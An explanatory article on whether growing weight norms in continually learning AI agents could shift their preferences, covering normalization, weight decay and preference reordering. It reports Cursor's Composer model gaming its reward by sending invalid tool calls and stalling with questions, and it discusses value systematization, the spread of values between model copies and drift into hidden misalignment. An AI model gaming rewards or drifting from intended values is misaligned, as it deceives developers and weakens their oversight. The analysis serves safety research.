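# Value and preference drift from unchecked weight growth in continually learning agents

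## What would it mean for weight growth to change a learning agent's values?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. Developers usually stop training before release and leave the weights fixed afterwards. In continual learning, an agent keeps changing its weights while in use, and they tend to get larger unless some process limits them. Value drift from weight growth is a hypothesised effect in which the growth itself changes which outcomes the agent ranks higher, separately from anything the agent learns from its work.

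Because weights can be negative as well as positive, researchers usually measure their overall size by squaring each one, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The result is the weight norm, written ‖θ‖ for a list of weights θ. A network with just two weights, 3 and −4, has a weight norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. The list can be pictured as an arrow whose length is the norm and whose direction is set by the proportions between the weights. Learning can change both the length and the direction.

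### An assistant that learns every day

A coding assistant built on a language model might be updated every night. Its developer would turn that day's reactions from programmers into a reward signal, adjust the weights to make the behaviour they liked more likely, and release the new version in the morning. After a year, the assistant would have gone through 365 of these rounds without ever being reset.

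Something close to this already exists. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor used reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, to update their Composer model from live use as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the developers collect billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from people's sessions with the current version. They turn these into rewards, adjust all the weights, and test for regressions before releasing the new version.

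Composer learned some unwanted behaviors this way. The developers at first discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

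Those habits came from flaws in the reward, and Jackson and colleagues give no figures for the size of Composer's weights. The episode still illustrates that a continually learning agent will change its behaviour for many reasons. If an agent's weights have grown and its preferences have changed, that alone does not show that the growth caused the change.

Continually learning agents seem likely to become more common. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that when an imperfect agent still receives a reward signal after release, training it and then freezing its weights only delays the problem of continual learning. More such agents would complicate research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because some of it assumes frozen weights, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out.

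An agent's values, as the term is used here, are just its ranking of outcomes or actions, meaning which ones it scores or chooses above others. To tell whether they have changed, one has to find the part that does the scoring, called the evaluative component. Many reinforcement learning agents have a separate network for this, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action, while another network, the policy, learns to pick actions that the critic scores highly. Developers of language models often train a reward model, which guides training by scoring whole answers. The finished assistant usually has no separate evaluative part to inspect. Its evaluative component is its set of dispositions to choose one thing over another, which are stored in the same network as its knowledge of subjects such as Python.

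### Two meanings of "normalization"

One might think that growing weights are a solved problem, because most modern networks already include normalization. But the word covers two different things.

Activation normalization rescales the signals that pass through the network. Layer normalization, a common kind in language models, replaces each signal h at a layer with (h − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that layer's signals. This keeps the signals at a standard size regardless of the weights. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that it does not itself limit the weights. Limiting them requires weight control, which acts on the weights directly. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, clipping caps the weights at some maximum, and projection rescales a set of weights to a fixed norm.

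Activation normalization keeps weight growth from changing a network's outputs. If all the weights feeding a normalized layer double, the signals double, but so does their standard deviation, and dividing by it cancels the doubling. Thus f(cθ, x) = f(θ, x) for any input x and any positive number c. Growth does change how far the next update moves the outputs, because an update of a given size turns a longer weight vector less. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as an effective learning rate, which equals the nominal learning rate divided by ‖θ‖² for plain training steps, or by ‖θ‖ when the training algorithm standardises the size of each step. If the daily assistant's weight norm doubled over a year, the same nightly lesson would move its behaviour only a quarter as far with plain steps, or half as far with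 standardised ones.

In an experiment by Lyle and colleagues, networks with and without layer normalization deteriorated in different ways. The researchers trained small image networks to memorise random labels for a standard image dataset, then shuffled the labels and trained again, 500 times. The weights grew in both kinds of network, and both got worse at later tasks. The network's sensitivity to changes in its weights rose to unstable levels without layer normalization but fell sharply with it. When the researchers also rescaled the normalized network's weights to their original norm after each task, without changing their direction, it kept performing like a fresh network.

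So an agent can have extensive activation normalization but no weight control. Designers of reinforcement learning agents now often want both. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied critics whose value estimates diverged. They thought the most likely cause was the critic's predictions for unfamiliar actions, which triggered large updates that the training algorithm's momentum then compounded. Normalizing the critic's internal features stopped the divergence in a stress test. In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) started with a critic that already had activation normalization and found that its weights still grew. They added projection to a fixed norm for two of its layers and weight decay for the output layer.

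### The hypothesis in three links

The idea that weight growth changes values is really a chain of three claims, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

- The growth link: when an agent keeps learning, its weights grow unless some process checks them.
- The evaluation link: this growth alters how the agent's evaluative component ranks outcomes or actions.
- The safeguard link: restoring a check on the weights prevents the alteration.

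There is a biological parallel in the theory that synapses strengthen during waking and undergo a net weakening, or synaptic downscaling, mainly during sleep.

Evidence for one link gives little support to the others. An agent's weights can grow for years without changing its rankings. The safeguard link is also easy to confirm for the wrong reason. If the developer of the daily assistant restores last January's weights, last January's preferences will return too, whatever had changed them. A better test would shrink the weights while keeping the rest of what the assistant had learned.

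Most of the doubt is about the evaluation link, because weight growth can affect a preference in more than one way. Suppose the assistant is considering a risky change to someone's code. It scores asking the programmer first at 2 and making the edit straight away at 1, and it picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, roughly as language models pick their next word. It will ask first about 73% of the time.

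Suppose a year of growth doubles both scores, to 4 and 2. The assistant still prefers to ask, and does so about 88% of the time. This is sharpening, where the preference gets stronger but the ranking stays the same. Value drift requires the ranking to change. If the scores became 4 for asking and 5 for editing, the assistant would usually edit without asking, although nobody had intended that. Only uneven growth can produce this result, because multiplying every score by the same positive number cannot reorder them.

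Another possibility is rigidity, where the scores barely move from 2 and 1 even after the programmers spend a month complaining about needless questions. The assistant has lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things, so it is stuck with the preferences it had.

Reinforcement learning researchers already distinguish inflated scores from reordered ones. Palenicek and colleagues point out that a critic can badly overestimate future reward without changing the agent's actions, as long as the error is consistent. They therefore measured how much the error varied between situations, but even that was a poor guide to how well their agents learned. An uneven error is a reason to check whether an agent's choices have changed, but it doesn't prove that they have.

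Rigidity is also a problem, because developers want some values to change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, treats alignment as a moving target because new regulations, shifting cultural norms and newly discovered failures require corrections. Its formula for continual alignment combines a loss on current preferences with a penalty for departing from earlier aligned behaviour. A rigid assistant does badly on current preferences, while a drifting one departs from its earlier behaviour where nobody asked it to. The definition of value drift must therefore exclude changes that developers intend.

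### Why researchers expect values to change after release

Weight size does not appear in the best-developed arguments that an agent's values could change after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the forum sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani, Arike and others, 2026), covers these arguments and describes three routes to such change.

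The most straightforward possibility is that developers lose control over generalization, or how the agent carries the lessons of training into new situations. Before release, developers can choose training tasks carefully and remove those that reward bad conduct. Afterwards, the agent learns from whatever its job happens to reward. Composer's broken commands look like a mild case of this. One proposed analogy is to people at work, where billing by the hour can make someone less honest about their time, and a career in sales can make someone more manipulative. A suggested remedy is to do a small amount of character training, which reinforces the assistant's intended personality and principles, before each daily release.

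Another route is value systematization, a term Subramani and colleagues take from the researcher Richard Ngo. An agent systematizes its values when it starts treating them as special cases of something simpler and broader, much as a person with ordinary moral intuitions might become a utilitarian and care mainly about total welfare. They expect this to happen when an agent reflects, for instance when honesty and helpfulness conflict or when human preferences about a situation are poorly defined. A continual learner can keep any such conclusion after the conversation ends, which a chatbot without memory cannot do. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about what triggers systematization.

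Values might also spread between copies of a model running at the same time, if they share a memory bank or weight updates. The post draws here on an argument by Alex Mallen. A copy that wants long-term influence has a motive to pass its values on to future copies, so such values are especially likely to spread.

Weight growth is not on the list, which is explicitly not exhaustive. It would be an odd fit because the three listed routes depend on content (what the job rewards, what the agent concludes, and what one copy passes to another), whereas weight growth would have to change values regardless of what the agent was learning. It could still make the other routes worse. If growth lowers the effective learning rate, the nightly correction that ought to remove a bad habit will have less effect.

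The post also distinguishes bounded from unbounded updates. Unbounded updates can carry an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested before release, and the post considers all the risks it describes much more severe in that case. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, illustrates the difference. He trained a language model on seven tasks in a row and measured how far its internal representations of general mathematical text moved. When he let training change only a lookup table of stored word sequences, the representations had shifted by 25% after the first task and stayed at about that level through all seven. When he repeatedly trained one small add-on set of weights, the shift kept growing and reached 97%. Representations can move without any change in preferences, so this is evidence about how far an agent can move but provides little evidence about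 what its values will become.

Weight control does not make updates bounded in this sense. A fixed norm keeps the weight vector's length constant but lets it rotate to any direction, and in a fully normalized network only the direction affects the output. An assistant with perfectly controlled weight norms could still end up behaving very differently from the version its developer tested.

### Would damage produce new goals?

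*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) comes closest in the literature to describing how an agent's values could change regardless of what it learns. Its Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and imperfect tests. The paper argues, by analogy with thermodynamics, that alignment is a very specific arrangement of a system's weights and memory, like the heat in a warm pot in a cold room, and that haphazard changes will tend to scatter it. The hypothesis concerns the number of modifications, not the size of the weights, but the same reasoning would apply if weight growth disturbs a network haphazardly.

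The authors doubt the hypothesis and think it is probably false of current language model agents. Their small fine-tuning experiment gave mixed results. Misalignment that stays hidden from developers is also as specific an arrangement as alignment, so the argument needs a further reason why systems should move from alignment to hidden misalignment.

A commenter on the post raised an objection that bears on the evaluation link. Developers make an assistant by fine-tuning a base model, a network that has only learned to predict text. If later changes damage the fine-tuning, the system would by default be expected to slide back towards base-model behaviour. The commenter expected this to produce some incoherent bad behaviour but no misaligned goals. Coherent bad behaviour would need a separate cause, such as training the agent to complete tasks regardless of the consequences, and the commenter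 would not call that drift. Under the definition used here, it could count as value drift if the developers did not intend it, but weight growth would not be the cause.

The same comment concedes that some reinforcement learning agents keep a model of their environment separate from the value function that scores outcomes, so the value function could break while the environment model stayed intact. The agent would still understand its surroundings and could still plan, but its plans would serve the wrong ends.

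If the developer of the daily assistant retrains only the language model each night, damage to its preferences would probably come with damage to its coding, and users would notice. If the developer also retrains a separate reward model each night, that model's scores could become wrong while the assistant still coded well, and each later night of training would push the assistant further towards whatever the faulty scores favoured.

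## Why do weights grow when an agent keeps learning?

The claim that weights grow as an agent keeps learning is the best supported part of the hypothesis, because much of it follows from arithmetic that a reader can check by hand. At least four processes make weights grow, at very different speeds. One doubles the weights every few dozen steps, while under another the weights take a million steps to reach twice the size they had after a thousand.

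### Hebbian learning

The oldest account comes from brain research. Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is the idea that a connection between two neurons gets stronger when both are active together. Take a model neuron with inputs x and synaptic strengths w, whose output y is the weighted sum w·x. The simplest Hebbian rule changes the strengths at each step by

Δw = ηyx,

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each change. Nothing in this rule compares the output with a target, so there is no point at which the neuron has learned enough.

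A stronger connection makes the neuron more active, and more activity strengthens the connection. With a single input that always equals 1, the output equals the weight, and each step multiplies the weight by 1 + η. With η = 0.01, the weight doubles about every 70 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is about 21,000 times its original size. Adding inputs doesn't stop the growth. According to lecture slides from MIT, the squared norm of the weights changes at a rate of 2ηy², which is never negative.

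Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, found a way to stop the runaway. He began by dividing the strengths by their norm after every Hebbian step, which holds the norm at exactly 1, and then worked out what this amounts to when η is small. The answer, now known as Oja's rule, is

Δw = ηy(x − yw).

The extra term, −ηy²w, weakens every connection in proportion to its strength, and does so more when the neuron is more active. The squared norm now changes at a rate of 2ηy²(1 − ‖w‖²), so it rises when the norm is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. Oja suggested that real synapses might face a similar limit because they compete for resources such as receptor molecules. His rule controls only the length of w. The direction still depends on the inputs and settles on the pattern that accounts for the most variation in them.

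The correction also has to be fast. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, replaced the y² in Oja's weakening term with a running average of past activity. Averaging over a short period worked, but averaging over a long one made the neuron's activity oscillate, and they warn that runaway growth can return when the correction is slow. In simulated networks with a learning rule fitted to experiments, the correction had to act within seconds to minutes. They think this estimate could be off by a factor of five or ten, but probably not by a factor of a hundred.

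The best-studied biological correction, in which a neuron rescales all its incoming synapses together, takes hours to days. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* estimates that it is at least 100 times slower than the learning it would have to restrain. Zenke and Gerstner conclude that the brain must also have faster checks. This is a problem for any simple theory in which sleep alone prevents runaway growth, since a nightly correction would come hours too late.

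### Steps at right angles to the weights

Language models and most reinforcement learning agents learn by gradient descent instead. A loss function measures how badly the network performs. The gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and each update moves the weights the opposite way. Unlike a Hebbian neuron, such a network can run out of errors to correct, so it is less obvious why its weights should keep growing.

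One reason is activation normalization. Because it cancels any rescaling of the weights that feed it by a positive number c, the loss L stays the same too, so L(cθ) = L(θ). Moving the weights straight outwards or inwards makes no difference to the loss, which means the gradient has no component in that direction and must be perpendicular to the weights. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, prove this by differentiating both sides with respect to c. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step of length u always makes the weight vector longer:

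‖θ_new‖² = ‖θ_old‖² + u².

How fast the norm grows depends on whether the steps keep their length. Adam, the training algorithm behind most language models, rescales its steps to keep their length roughly constant. The steps are also approximately perpendicular to the weights, so t steps of length u add about tu² to the squared norm, and the norm grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps. If the norm starts at 1 and each step has length 0.01, then 10,000 steps add 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 to the squared norm, which raises the norm to √2, or about 1.41. Reaching a norm of 10 takes 990,000 steps.

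Plain gradient steps get shorter as the weights grow, because the gradient of a scale-invariant loss is inversely proportional to the norm of the weights. If g is the length of the gradient at norm 1, each step has length u = ηg/‖θ‖. Each step therefore adds η²g²/N to the squared norm N, and so adds about 2η²g² to N². If g stays constant, N grows as the square root of time and the norm grows as the fourth root. Starting again from a norm of 1 and a first step of 0.01, the norm is 1.32 after 10,000 steps and 3.8 after 990,000. *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (2019) extends the analysis to training with momentum, where each update carries over part of the previous ones, and finds that the norm grows almost monotonically.

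All of this growth comes from taking steps of finite size, as *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) points out. Twice as many steps of half the length cover the same distance but add only half as much to the squared norm. Every perpendicular step that lengthens the weight vector also rotates it. So if the normalized layers of the daily assistant have grown in this way, they have also changed direction, which is another possible cause of any change in its preferences.

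In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) measured 104 saved versions of T5, a language model with 220 million weights. The norm of the weights rose almost exactly as the square root of the number of training steps, with faster growth in the later layers. The updates were never closely aligned with the weights. The cosine of the angle between them rose to about 0.15 early in training, then fell towards zero, the value for perpendicular vectors.

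Their explanation depends partly on T5's learning rate, which fell during training as 1/√t. They assume that step length is proportional to the learning rate times the weight norm, so the falling rate and rising norm cancel out, keeping step length roughly constant. Finding that steps are perpendicular to the weights also doesn't show that normalization caused the growth, because random steps are perpendicular to the weights on average too.

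### Preference data without contradictions

The argument from normalization doesn't apply to a network's final layer, which usually has no normalization after it, so the size of its weights affects the output. In a reward model, this layer produces the score.

Developers commonly train reward models on pairs of answers, where a person has chosen one and rejected the other. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights w, and let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. Then w·d is the margin by which the model prefers the chosen answer, and the usual training loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−w·d)). A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, a margin of 2 gives 0.13, and a margin of 4 gives 0.02. Once w puts every pair in the right order, scaling it up increases every margin and lowers the loss, no matter how large w already is.

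Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes in this situation. They call data linearly separable if some w gets every example right. After many steps,

w(t) ≈ ŵ log t,

with a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. The growth is only logarithmic because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margins rise. With a single pair and a single feature, the weight roughly follows dw/dt = e^(−w), whose solution is w = log t.

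The direction of w also settles slowly, with its distance from the final direction shrinking as 1/log t, while the loss falls much faster, as 1/t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training on such data as increasing the norm of w while slowly rotating it towards the final direction. A reward model could therefore have almost no training loss while its weights are still growing and changing direction.

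The theorem assumes fixed features, a fixed dataset and plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam can lead to a different direction. The theorem also assumes that the data contain no contradictions. Suppose 73% of programmers want the assistant to ask before a risky edit, 27% want it to go ahead, and the features do not distinguish the two groups. The loss is then lowest at a margin of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so the weights stop growing there. But a large network can often tell individual cases apart and fit them all, which makes the data separable again.

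A continual learner also keeps receiving new preference pairs. A pair that contradicts a confident score produces a large gradient in the opposite direction, so this kind of weight growth lasts only while people mostly agree with the model.

### Noise

An agent with nothing left to learn will still change its weights if training continues. Each update uses a random sample of the data, so the gradient contains noise, and the noise remains even when the average gradient is zero. The weights then take a random walk. If a noisy step δ averages zero and has typical length u, the expected squared norm after the step is

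E‖θ + δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + 2θ·E[δ] + E‖δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + u².

This is the same increase as for a perpendicular step, but it holds only on average and needs no activation normalization.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, modelled training as a random walk of this kind. With Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate η per step, so u² = η²C for a group of C weights. A group of 100 weights with a learning rate of 0.001 therefore takes steps of length 0.01, as in the earlier example. Real training isn't pure noise, but Kosson and colleagues found that their predictions held well for a variety of networks.

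Noise is the source of growth that best fits the hypothesis, because it does not depend on what the agent is learning. But when a weight's growth makes the output worse, the loss rises and gradient updates counteract the growth. The random walk can therefore continue freely only in directions that have little effect on the loss.

In practice, the sources of weight growth are hard to separate. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a million images of handwritten digits, one at a time, and shuffled the pixel positions every 5,000 images. The weight norm rose gradually under both plain gradient descent and Adam. Some of that rise presumably came from learning the new arrangements and some from noise.

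### How weight decay turns growth into a balance

Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the strength of the decay. Combined with steps that add u² to the squared norm N, this gives

N_new = (1 − ηλ)²N + u² ≈ N − 2ηλN + u².

The updates add a fixed amount to the squared norm N, while decay removes a fixed proportion of it. The two balance when N = u²/(2ηλ). With u = 0.01, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, this gives N = 5, or a norm of about 2.24. Weights that start with a norm of 1 grow to about 2.24 and stay there, and weights that start at 10 shrink to the same value.

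For plain gradient steps, u depends on the norm, so the formula changes. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, calculated that the norm should settle at a value proportional to the fourth root of η/λ. His measurements on a small image network resembled this prediction when training had time to converge. Under either formula, raising the learning rate while keeping λ the same raises the equilibrium norm, so a developer who does this should expect the agent's weights to grow for a while even though the decay is working.

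Weights take time to reach equilibrium. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) shows that the starting norm stops mattering after on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 in the example. After the first 10,000 steps the norm would be 1.31, close to the 1.41 it would reach without decay. This may be why Merrill and colleagues saw growth in small language models despite standard weight decay, since they trained those models for only five passes over small collections of text. Even a slow return to equilibrium is useful. *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) notes that one very large gradient can inflate normalized weights so much that learning almost stops, and proposes decay to help the network recover.

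The balance may not be steady. In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) derived an exact equation for how the effective learning rate of normalized weights changes at each step. They solved a simple regression problem without noise and found that, with a constant learning rate and constant decay, any small departure from the balance point grows and the system keeps oscillating. The departures grow slowly when ηλ is small. In the example above, a departure would take about 200,000 steps to become 2.7 times as large. Oscillation is different from unlimited growth. Lowering the learning rate over time removes the oscillation in their model, but an agent that must keep learning cannot lower its learning rate forever.

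### When growth really is unchecked

Ordinary training limits weight growth even without weight decay, because developers usually lower the learning rate and then stop training. If step t had size 0.01/t, all the steps together would never add more than 0.00017 to the squared norm. A continual learner on that schedule would soon stop learning, so its steps have to stay large enough to be useful, and they keep adding to the squared norm.

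Suppose the daily assistant takes 1,000 training steps a night, or 365,000 a year. The table shows a group of 100 normalized weights with a starting norm of 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and a first step of length 0.01.

| Type of update | Norm after one year | Eventual norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length steps, no decay | 6.1 | No limit |
| Plain gradient steps, no decay | 2.9 | No limit, but slower growth |
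| Fixed-length steps, λ = 0.0001 | 6.0 | 22.4, after decades |
| Fixed-length steps, λ = 0.01 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With λ = 0.0001, weight decay barely limits the growth of the assistant's weights. They have a finite equilibrium but will not get near it in the product's lifetime. Developers could use stronger decay, but Lyle and colleagues warn that too much of it slows learning. Developers also commonly exempt some numbers from decay, such as the biases, which are constants that a network adds to its signals, so only the loss limits how large these numbers grow.

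The loss does not penalize growth in the weights that feed normalized layers. It can even push the weights in a reward model's final layer to grow, because if the preference data contain no contradictions, the loss keeps falling as those weights get larger.

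## Do larger weights change what an agent prefers, or only how strongly?

When an agent's scores all grow by the same factor, its preferences become stronger but keep their order, which can change if the scores grow unevenly. Which happens depends on how the network is built, and in some common designs the order can change even when every weight grows at the same rate.

Suppose the daily assistant must choose between a quick patch (option A) and a thorough fix (option B). On speed and caution, A scores (1, 0.2) and B scores (0.4, 1). The assistant multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of (1, 1), B totals 1.4 and A totals 1.2. Under the same exponential choice rule as before, known as softmax, the assistant chooses B 55% of the time.

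### Even growth

Multiplying both weights by ten sharpens the assistant's preference. The totals become 14 and 12, so B is still ahead, but the assistant now chooses it 88% of the time.

The same thing happens in a simple kind of deep network. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive signals on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the input to a ReLU therefore doubles its output. If every weight in the network grows by a factor c, the first layer's signals grow by c. The second layer multiplies these larger signals by larger weights, so its signals grow by c², and so on. A network with L layers and no biases therefore obeys

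f(cθ, x) = c^L f(θ, x).

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, point out that only the direction of a homogeneous network's weights matters for its predictions. Small amounts of weight growth multiply across layers. If the weights in each of ten layers grow by 10%, the outputs grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, which would raise an assistant's preference for option B from 55% to 63%.

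In this simple design, every signal passes through every layer, so all the outputs are multiplied by the product of the layers' growth factors, even if the layers grow at different rates. If five layers grew by 20% and the other five stayed the same, every output would grow by a factor of about 2.5. Activation normalization weakens the effect. If it is applied after every layer except the last, 10% growth in every layer raises the outputs by only 10%.

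However, training always does more than scale the weights. Lyu and Li prove that networks of this kind behave much like the simple reward model that Soudry and colleagues analysed: their weights keep growing and changing direction after the network fits its training data. The change in direction could alter an agent's ranking, even though growth alone would not.

Some evidence suggests that overconfidence in real networks is close to what would result from scaling up all their scores by the same factor. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that image classifiers were often much more confident than accurate. For one network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points. Dividing all its final scores by a single number, called the temperature, cut the gap to 1.3 points and left its top choices unchanged. They also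 tried a method that could learn a different factor for each category, and it learned nearly the same factor for all of them. These classifiers learned once from a fixed dataset, so a continual learner's scores might not grow as evenly.

### Uneven growth

Now suppose only the assistant's speed weight grows, from 1 to 1.5. A now scores higher, 1.7 to 1.6, so the assistant prefers the quick patch. The order switches once the speed weight is more than 4/3 of the caution weight, however large or small the two weights are.

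| Weights (speed, caution) | Weight norm | Total for A | Total for B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | B, 55% of the time |
| (10, 10) | 14.14 | 12 | 14 | B, 88% |
| (1.5, 1) | 1.80 | 1.7 | 1.6 | A, 52% |
| (15, 10) | 18.03 | 17 | 16 | A, 73% |
| (1, 0.7) | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.1 | A, 51% |

The ranking stays the same when the weight norm increases tenfold, but it reverses in one case where the norm increases by 27% and in another, the last row, where the norm falls. A developer who monitored only the norm would learn very little about the assistant's preferences. In the fourth row, uneven growth puts A slightly ahead, and even growth then turns that preference into a strong one.

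Biases are a common cause of uneven scaling. Suppose the totals of 1.2 and 1.4 come from a two-layer network whose final layer adds a bias of 0.3 to option A, so that A leads by 1.5 to 1.4. If every weight and the bias double, the original totals quadruple because they pass through both layers, but the bias only doubles. A now totals 4.8 + 0.6 = 5.4 and B totals 5.6, so B takes the lead. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, work out how to scale such a network's outputs evenly. In the two-layer case, the final bias would have to quadruple whenever everything else doubled.

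Residual connections, which carry a signal around a layer and add it back afterwards, have a similar effect. Suppose information about speed passes through two layers, while information about caution skips one. If all the weights double, the influence of speed quadruples while the influence of caution only doubles. A then wins by 4.4 to 3.6, although every weight has grown by the same factor. Growth of just over a third would be enough to reverse the preference here. *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins* (2019) notes more generally that in a sum of networks, the deeper ones scale by a higher power, and that training will tend to discard the shallowest.

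Language models have residual connections throughout, and their attention heads use softmax to set how much each word counts when combining information from different words. Suppose a head gives 55% of its attention to a request for speed and 45% to a request for caution, and the assistant uses these percentages as its two weights. B wins by 0.67 to 0.64. If growth in the network's weights multiplies the head's internal scores by ten, the split sharpens to 88% and 12%, and the assistant's preference reverses, with A winning by 0.90 to 0.47.

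To test how much even growth changes trained language models, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the direction of the internal representations before and after. In the final layer, the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa, where 1 would mean no change in direction. Most untrained networks scored about 0. The representations of trained models thus seem fairly robust to even growth. But a high cosine doesn't guarantee the same choices. For example, the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.98 but rank A and B differently.

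The effect of weight growth also depends on which parts of the agent are still learning. Developers often freeze part of a network and train the rest. In a plain stack of layers without biases, the outputs still scale together when some layers are frozen. But if a frozen part makes its own contribution to the total, its influence shrinks as the other contributions grow. For example, an assistant with a frozen caution weight of 1 would switch to the quick patch as soon as its speed weight passed 1.33.

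An agent with several reward models could have the same problem. For example, one reward model might score speed and another caution, with the developer adding their scores together. If programmers always agree about which answer is faster, the first model's training data contain no contradictions, and the weights in its final layer can keep growing. If they disagree about how much caution is appropriate, the second model's weights will stop growing much sooner. Speed would gradually gain influence even though no programmer had started to value it more. This is probably the most plausible way for weight growth alone to cause value drift, but it is a thought experiment.

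### When sharpening is a problem by itself

An agent can become less safe without any change in how it ranks A and B. Suppose the assistant asks the programmer what to do unless it gives one option a probability of at least 80%. With weights of (1, 1), its top option gets 55%, so it asks. If the weights grow to (10, 10), the same option gets 88% and the assistant acts without asking, because the scores have grown while the developer's threshold has stayed fixed. If asking counts as one of the assistant's actions, this is also value drift, because the assistant now prefers acting to asking in a situation where it used to prefer asking.

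Such thresholds are a common reason for wanting reliable confidence estimates. Guo and colleagues give the example of a medical system that should hand control to a doctor when its confidence in a diagnosis is low. They also found that confidence was less reliable in models trained with less weight decay, and that it kept getting more reliable as decay increased well past the point that was best for accuracy. They did not claim that the relationship was causal.

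*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia et al., 2020) examines how this overconfidence develops. The researchers trained an image classifier for 350 passes through its data. After pass 150, its loss kept falling on test images it classified correctly but rose on those it got wrong, because it was becoming more confident in its mistakes. They attribute this partly to "weight magnification", in which training enlarges the weights to push probabilities closer to 100%. As evidence, they report that the weight norm of the classifier's final layer overtook that of networks trained with focal loss, a loss function that puts less pressure on networks to make confident predictions. The timing fits their explanation, although changing the loss function affects more than the size of the weights.

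Sharpening also reduces exploration, or how often an agent tries options it currently thinks are worse. At 55%, the assistant tries the quick patch in 45 of every 100 decisions. At 88%, it does so in 12 of every 100, and with weights of (50, 50) it would do so about once in 22,000. If programmers' needs changed so that quick patches became the better option, the assistant would take a very long time to learn this from its own experience.

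Researchers measure exploration with entropy, which for two options is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain. The assistant's entropy falls from 0.99 bits to 0.53 when its weights grow tenfold. Reinforcement learning often reduces a language model's entropy so far that the model almost always gives the same response, which is called entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more a model's entropy collapsed, the less reliable its confidence was. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that methods for maintaining entropy also helped models learn tasks in sequence, as continual learners must.

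However, an agent's entropy could collapse, and its exploration with it, even if its weights were controlled, so collapse is not a sign that weights have grown. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that collapse depends partly on clipping, a rule that limits the size of training updates. Limiting updates that make good responses more likely lowers entropy, while limiting updates that make bad responses less likely raises it.

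### What happens when one reward is much larger than another

The closest experimental evidence on uneven scaling concerns the size of rewards, not weights. DQN, an early agent that learned to play Atari video games, was trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 because scores differed enormously between games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, but clipping made it count the same as eating a pellet.

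van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a method called PopArt. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns, the totals of future reward that the agent is trying to predict. The network learns to predict (return − μ)/σ, so its targets stay at a standard size. Whenever σ changes to σ′, PopArt multiplies the final layer's weights by σ/σ′ and adjusts the bias, which keeps the predictions the same in the original units. The final layer's weights can therefore shrink a hundredfold without changing any of the agent's value estimates.

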